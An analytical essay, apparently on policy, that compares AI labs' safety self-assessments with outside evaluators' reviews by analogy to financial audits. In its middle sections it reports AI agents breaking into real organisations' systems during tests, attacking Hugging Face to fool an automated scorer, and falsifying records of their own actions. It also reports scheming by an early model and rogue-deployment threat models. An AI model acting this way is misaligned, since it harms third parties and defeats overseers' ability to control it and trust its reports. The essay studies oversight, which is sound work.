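Agreement on a rating also means less than it seems to. "Very low" has no fixed meaning, so Anthropic and METR could both use it even if Anthropic meant a chance of one in 10,000 and METR meant one in 500. METR also knew Anthropic's rating before it chose its own. In the experiment by Earley and colleagues, knowing management's rating swayed auditors without their intending it.

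All four verdicts come from one reviewer and concern one lab, and two concern the same model. If METR rejected half of all such ratings, it would still accept four in a row about one time in 16. Anthropic also allowed the reviews when it was mostly free to refuse, and a lab with more to hide would be less likely to do so. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence of how METR would judge another lab's self-assessment, or how another reviewer would judge Anthropic's.

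## Which safety failures labs found themselves and which outsiders found

METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's arguments, so it mostly found weak evidence and ratings it could dispute. Learning what a lab overlooks requires checking who found each actual failure, how long it had lasted and what the lab had said beforehand.

### Eleven months without a bioweapons filter

Anthropic itself appears to have discovered that its bioweapons classifiers had not run on contractors' chats. The contractors were testing and rating its models on what it calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that the contractors' traffic carried a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers and the logging. Without logs, staff could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts. A company would have the same fault if one setting could disable both the second signature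 on payments and the monthly check of those payments.

Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people who had this access. Anthropic admits that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors, for instance as a red-teamer (a tester who tries to make a model misbehave).

Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

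That is good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have been hardest to spot. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in a February 2026 report that did not consider these platforms. In August it changed the February rating to "low", much as a company restates its accounts. It also said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A reviewer could not have found the gap in the February report's text, but could have asked which traffic the classifiers did not cover.

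An outsider exposed another failure on the same platforms. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

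Anthropic's August report also disclosed that its training had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimates of the affected share of training episodes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had earlier believed it had removed almost all such exposure. When METR asked about an older model in 2025, Anthropic had at first called this kind of training pressure negligible.

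### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic found its next failure only after OpenAI disclosed one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

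Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious intrusion, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew this was false. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

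In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that dated from January, three months before the earliest case in the first account. The first search had missed it. Anthropic's own staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, and they might not have found it otherwise. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

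Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A random 5% sample, for example, would have had only a 30% chance of including any of the seven runs. Anthropic also concedes that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic also changed its view of how severe the incidents were. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had described the systems they attacked as simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

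By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It reached this harsher view before METR reported. The July account was early, and Anthropic says it had prioritized speed.

Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release, though its system cards had described milder forms of both problems.

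The incidents also help explain why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The more cautious rating was therefore partly a response to incidents that Anthropic began looking for only after OpenAI's announcement.

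### The same model in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own test. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

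*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An extract from AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), shows that the activity began on 25 July and that the attempts failed without any known harm. Anthropic had identified its own Mythos 5 incident on 24 July but did not disclose it until 30 July.

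Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so it learned something about the models as well as that its own precautions had been inadequate. Outside evaluators can have control failures too, but this one lasted three days rather than months because someone was monitoring outbound network traffic.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The victim helped uncover the incident that set off Anthropic's search. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged odd activity in a cybersecurity test, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the main attack had run from 11 to 13 July.

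Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. But OpenAI's technical report lists signs of trouble long before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
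- On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that an internal server had been compromised. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first of these sightings to understand what its agents were doing. For most of that time, the problem was judging severity as much as detection, since some employees had seen the behaviour but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. When a lab says it was unaware of a problem, it therefore matters which people there were unaware.

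OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. METR found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. It also found that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting answers they had not earned.

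METR's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because the agents were trying to deceive their graders. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. An auditor would face the same difficulty if a clerk had altered some of the delivery notes in the sample.

METR could not check the missed warnings because OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The investigation therefore did not cover the May sighting or the discovery on 20 July. Readers depend on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, for information about both.

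### An early Claude Opus 4 and a disputed safeguard

Outsiders sometimes find a problem while the lab can still fix it. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception in test scenarios that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025. It said that it had seen similar behaviour in the same version, that the behaviour came largely from the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and that it had mitigated the problem before release. The case therefore doesn't clearly show outsiders finding a failure that the lab had missed. It resembles the faults that managers repair before year-end, except that Anthropic disclosed it publicly.

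In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project used published documents to accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework calls for safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. California law prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

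OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which it published the day it released the model.

This dispute is about what OpenAI had promised, so more testing would not settle it. OpenAI wrote the criteria itself and explained how it interpreted them only once it had a model to release. It may well have intended that interpretation all along, but people who had read the framework earlier could reasonably have expected more protection.

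### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered the companies together instead of reviewing one lab's argument. The report's central question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

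METR based the judgment about motive partly on incidents that companies had reported publicly or disclosed to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

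In separate exercises, METR found weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, according to METR itself and to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack two months later fits METR's conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but the agents organised on a large scale without permission. Once OpenAI investigated the July alarm, it connected the agents to the attack in about a day. The reassuring part of METR's conclusion depends on the company investigating seriously, but in June OpenAI's staff had let the test continue.

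### The cases side by side

| Failure | Who found it | How long it lasted | What the lab had said or decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive early version of Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research; Anthropic had seen similar behaviour | Mitigated before release | Had not yet released the model |
| Classifiers off for contractors' chats | Anthropic | About 11 months | Rated the risk "very low" |
| Contractors' unauthorised use of models | An outsider, through a tip | Several weeks | Had left the platforms out of its risk report |
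| Written reasoning exposed to grading | Anthropic | Several generations of models | Had believed almost all leaks were gone |
| Claude models in real systems | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure and then by preparing files for METR | January to July 2026 | Had reported milder misbehaviour |
| Unsanctioned actions in a UK test | AISI | Three days | Anthropic had reported milder misbehaviour |
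| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | About eight weeks from the first sighting | Staff had advised that the test could continue |
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project alleged a breach | In dispute | OpenAI says its framework did not require them |
| Deception and overreach at four companies | The companies and METR | Varied | Some incidents were public, others private |

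Anthropic found two of these nine without any known prompting from outside, and both had lasted a long time. The table can't show what share of all failures labs catch, because nobody can list the failures that neither side has found, just as audit firms' files omit the deficiencies that managers and auditors both missed. The table also omits any problem that a lab found, fixed and never mentioned, so it may understate how well labs find their own faults.

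Labs also differ in how much they admit. If two labs each have ten failures in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes two, the more candid lab will seem four times as dangerous. Anthropic appears in most of the rows partly because it publishes long reports about its own mistakes, some of which Mowshowitz did not expect it to reveal. Another lab may have a short public list of failures because it has better controls, looks less carefully or discloses less.

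The rates are not comparable even in the cases with exact counts. Models misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, but in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500. AISI deliberately gave its models internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have obtained it. They also tested different mixes of models on different tasks.

The cases are also not independent, because OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search for similar incidents. The labs may have disclosed several incidents in one summer because they had started looking for them rather than because their models had suddenly become worse.

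METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. If every lab used the same definitions and published its totals, readers could compare the labs' findings. But a lab that searched harder would report more incidents, and readers would still need a separate estimate of how many had gone unnoticed by everyone.

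## What outside evaluators may see, say and demand

Readers can't search a lab's records for unreported failures, so they depend on what outside evaluators can find and publish. A financial audit earns trust partly because, under its rules, the auditor applies fixed criteria, sees the evidence and questions staff, controls its own opinion, stays independent of the client, can force a correction, and has its work inspected. Readers can judge a review of an AI lab by the same six conditions. Recent reviews do best on access to evidence and staff, and worst on the power to force a correction and on inspection of the evaluator's work.

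### Fixed criteria

An auditor judges controls against a framework the company did not write, and the definition of a material weakness rarely changes. Near the start of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists five changes to its own policy since the previous report. Two concern danger thresholds and one the scope of redactions. A reviewer can still judge whether the report's argument is sound, but readers may struggle to tell whether a new verdict reflects a change in the risk or in the criteria.

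Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs' safety claims are too general for anyone to cleanly confirm or disprove. She also argues that no lab's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

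Cotra would therefore rather see outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, than certify labs' claims. METR did this kind of investigation when it estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The result, a figure with a wide range around it, may be more useful than a yes or no. But it can't serve as an audit opinion, because nobody has agreed in advance which figure would count as a failure of Anthropic's safeguards.

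### Access to evidence

A financial auditor whose client restricts the work must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. An outside evaluator of an AI lab gets the access that the lab agrees to give, which has varied widely. For the 2025 pilot review, METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public would not see. For the October 2026 review of the misalignment section, it had only Anthropic's internal report.

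The METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment worked about 1,100 hours in all, assuming 40-hour weeks. The audit of a large public company can take tens of thousands of hours. METR needed less time because it was studying one question rather than a whole set of accounts, but the comparison gives an idea of how much one such team could check.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access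 than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

This kind of access should help most with detection gaps, because an evaluator inside the company can ask questions such as why a system's logs are missing. Even a request for files can expose a failure. Anthropic's staff found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while assembling transcripts for METR.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had reached agreements with the embedded assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so it matters what that scope leaves out. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI excluded its own response from the investigation, even though OpenAI staff had missed the warnings during that response.

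### Staff who can speak freely

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

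The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. Either way, employees who don't know what OpenAI allows them to share may tell evaluators less, and evaluators can't easily notice what is left out.

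US law restricts the company more when the outsider is a financial auditor. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the related SEC rule forbid directors, officers and people acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor, including by leaving out material facts. The ban wouldn't settle a case like OpenAI's, because a company may still discipline employees who break confidentiality rules.

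California's SB 53 protects AI safety staff more narrowly. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. These recipients do not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR can't count on this protection.

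### Vetoes, redactions and delays

An auditor writes its own opinion, and the company must publish it in the annual report. Labs have kept more control over what their evaluators publish, though the terms differ:

| Review or arrangement | What evaluators could see | What the lab could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Block publication or redact any part |
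| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and staff | Redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for its embedded METR team, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access | Require narrow redactions, but not block publication |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

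A lab's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the evaluator never changes a word. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews of a lab, four of them critical, and the lab blocks two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, two of them critical, so the critical share appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. Outsiders won't know about the two blocked reviews unless the evaluator is allowed to disclose the veto.

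Anthropic didn't use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes, mostly to wording, after Anthropic's feedback, and that they expected different terms to govern later work. Anthropic also had a chance to edit METR's summary on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Readers of such a summary should look for a statement of what changed, although the chance to edit doesn't show that Anthropic softened anything.

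The November assessment had better terms on paper, but readers saw less of the evidence. Although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they would not if Anthropic had been able to hide the redactions too.

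Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, since the evidence was about how to speed up AI research, but a company would also want to hide such information from competitors. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more, because both would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages.

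In its updated review of the February report, METR says it did not consider whether leaving out the non-public material was appropriate. Evaluators who have seen such material are among the few people who could tell readers whether the lab left out too much.

Financial auditors publish even less of their evidence than METR did. Investors read an opinion of a page or two and never see the files behind it. They can accept this because the PCAOB can read those files and investors can sue an auditor whose opinion was badly wrong. Secrecy is a bigger problem in an AI review because nobody has the job of reading the unpublished evidence on the public's behalf.

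### Parliament's request for the full report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) defended the redactions on the same commercial grounds Anthropic had given in November, and called the harm to outside verification a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

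Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for the unredacted report again, this time explicitly in confidence, and gave Anthropic until 11 December. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He also argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to scrutinise it.

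Byrne's argument is stronger, because a document that stays confidential can't speed up a competitor. Anthropic could answer that parliamentary committees sometimes leak, or that other legislatures would ask for the same thing. It could reduce the risk of a leak by letting a few members or advisers read the report in a secure room. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but the House has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company.

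Confidential disclosure could also become routine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures such as how labs divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert human control. It suggests that labs could share sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key government officials, and that governments could combine reports from several companies into industry totals. These totals would show whether research was speeding up without revealing each company's secrets, although with only a few large labs, each might be able to work out a good deal about the others.

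### Payment and social ties

Companies pay their financial auditors, and in the Gujarat trial auditors became far more truthful once they no longer depended on the plants they audited. METR is more financially independent than a financial auditor. It gets most of its funding from donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier labs. It does accept many free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. In the November assessment, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny.

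Not all evaluators think they should work unpaid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in older industries. Donors may not pay for enough evaluators to cover every lab, and they can have interests of their own. A central pool funded by all the labs, like the one in Gujarat, could pay evaluators without making any of them depend on a single client.

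*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges wrote the essay in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The most serious objection is social, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if held to an accountant's standard of independence.

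Gyges also thinks METR's money is less independent than it looks:

- The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, even if METR would never resell them.
- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme.
- Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

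Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. The chain of funding is long, and a donor several steps away has much less influence over an evaluator than a client who pays it directly. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because people may go easy on friends without noticing.

The accountant's standard is less strict about friendship than Gyges suggests. The SEC's detailed rules bar auditors from investing in a client, and they also cover spouses, live-in partners, and close relatives in certain jobs at the client. They don't list friends or former partners. But under a more general rule, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. Several close friendships between a review team and the people it reviews might fail that test, but a shared building alone probably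 wouldn't.

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it can't contradict Anthropic. In May METR (2026) publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's position on the early-warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic could easily have found excuses to omit both findings. But METR has never rejected an overall risk rating, and a friendly reviewer might also criticise details without challenging the main conclusion.

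In her essay on transparent evidence, Cotra offers a way to judge evaluators without first settling how independent they are. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see whether they asked hard questions and drew reasonable conclusions. A lab would then gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she wants outsiders to have to trust as few of the evaluators' judgment calls as possible.

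An imperfectly independent review can still tell readers a lot if it states what the reviewers saw, what the lab removed and whom they know. But the November assessment shows how easily such a review can fall short, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that outsiders would have needed to assess METR's judgment.

### The power to force a correction

A financial auditor who finds a material weakness can publish an adverse opinion even if the managers disagree. If the auditor resigns, the company must promptly tell investors and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit, and the auditor can say publicly whether the company's account is right. A public company can also dismiss its auditor, but the same disclosure rules apply and it must hire another.

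METR can't order Anthropic to change a rating, delay a model or repair a safeguard. Gyges points out that Anthropic can also end METR's access at its discretion, and that METR's staff know this. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers to demand records and order changes. Gyges would have preferred Anthropic to sign an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers as well as the right to publish.

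Persuasion has worked several times anyway. Anthropic revised its pilot report after METR's questions, and in November it accepted within days that it had met the threshold in dispute. But METR was persuading a company that was willing to listen, during a year of unusual public attention to AI risk. Its record is weak evidence of what would happen if a finding could delay an important model by six months.

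A lab could, for example, promise in advance to publish the evaluator's rating beside its own, or to explain publicly within 30 days why it had rejected a recommendation. The lab would still make its own decisions, but either promise would make it harder to ignore an evaluator quietly.

### Who inspects the evaluator

The PCAOB inspects auditors' files, and adverse opinions became more common after it criticised audit firms' work. No public body inspects the work of METR or Apollo Research, so readers learn about these evaluators' mistakes mostly from the evaluators themselves.

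METR has been fairly open about its own security incidents, disclosing two that it called near-misses (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and METR has since spent more on security.

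That account is itself a self-assessment, with the same weaknesses as the labs' own. The incidents also give labs a fair reason for caution, because an evaluator with employee-like access holds secrets worth stealing. An outside inspector could therefore reassure the labs by checking METR's security, and the public by checking its judgments.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would help with independence but wouldn't show whether METR's technical work is good. A second team of evaluators could test that by repeating a sample of METR's analyses from the same unredacted evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

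An evaluator's work is difficult to repeat from public material, even when the evaluator tries to be open. METR published an appendix on its methods with its report on the Hugging Face attack, but Cotra notes that METR did not share its prompts or code.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law still leaves most of these terms to the labs. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used none can comply by saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This prohibition affects the labs' self-assessments more than outside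 reviews.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like the California law, it relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, and it requires developers to file those reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires labs to obtain anything like an auditor's opinion.

The European Union comes closer. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

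Signatories also send their own report on each model to the EU's AI Office, redacted only where national security law requires it. This gives a regulator access to material withheld from the public, which is much of what Byrne wants for his committee. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter a great deal while so few organisations do this work.

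Congress has several proposals before it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Anthropic has circulated a different bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

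Licensing would hold evaluators to minimum standards and, as with accountants, give them a license they could lose. It could also shrink an already small field, or keep out researchers who are good at finding faults in models but don't meet the licensing requirements. For now, the US government relies partly on a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which companies including Anthropic made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

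UK legislators are asking whether voluntary arrangements are enough. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), Byrne's committee listed questions for an October hearing. They included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing before release, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

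### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can describe anything from a reading of the lab's own report to months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. The higher the level, the more confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusions.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information. At level 2, they see more, rely less on the company's statements and look at how the whole organisation manages risk. The upper levels require increasingly strong evidence that the company isn't deceiving the auditor. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to cheat. Brundage and co-authors treat level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal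 for the most advanced developers, while the upper levels need further research.

METR's October 2026 review fits at or below level 1, since it rested entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote. The November assessment had access closer to level 2, but it covered one question rather than Anthropic's risk management as a whole. Neither was near level 4. After the 2025 pilot, METR said that its review practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

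The scale mostly measures how well an auditor can find the truth, so readers need to check separately what the auditor may publish and what the lab must do about the findings. A team could spend a year inside a lab with full access and reach level 2 or 3, even if the lab redacted the team's best evidence and ignored its advice. The law largely settles those matters before a financial audit begins, but at an AI lab the contract settles them, so evaluators should publish the contract's main terms with every review.

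## How far to trust a lab's self-assessment

A reader of a self-assessment has to decide how much less to believe it than the lab's wording invites. That reduction, the discount, should depend on the claim and on who has checked it. One way to work it out is:

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false.
2. Find out who set the criteria.
3. Look for an outside opinion and check what it covered.
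4. Name the gap between the two opinions: detection, severity or support.
5. Ask whether the outsider had evidence that did not come from the lab.
6. Adjust the chance that the claim is wrong.
7. List what to request next.

Suppose an invented lab, Tarn, publishes a risk report in December and calls its safeguards against biological weapons "adequate".

### Making the claim testable

Nobody can test a claim that safeguards are "adequate". A testable claim could be that on 1 December Tarn's classifiers screened every conversation with its models, including those with staff and contractors, and blocked at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. That claim would be false if even one platform was unscreened.

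Labs don't always publish enough for readers to do this. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety claims, writes in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have met OpenAI's "High" security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he also criticises OpenAI for not saying which results would have changed its mind about the biological risk from its o3 model. OpenAI placed o3 just short of its danger threshold, even though the model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four tests. A claim that readers can't restate should barely change what they already believed.

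Restating a claim can also show how many things must be true for it to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment's conclusion depended on all seven of its parts. If the parts were independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each part, and 95% confidence in each part would give only 70% confidence in the conclusion. Supporting the conclusion with several different arguments could make it less fragile.

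Tarn wrote its own criteria, so if it lowered the required blocking rate from 98% to 95% in October, a reader should ask whether the safeguards would have met the earlier requirement. A lab may also decide when to involve outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations, because OpenAI promised to work with them only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing.

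### What the outside opinion covers

Most published test results have no result from another party to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them.

Suppose an evaluator tested Tarn's public service for three weeks in September and agreed that the safeguards were adequate. That opinion is little evidence about contractors' platforms or a model that Tarn released in November. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding once those assumptions no longer hold.

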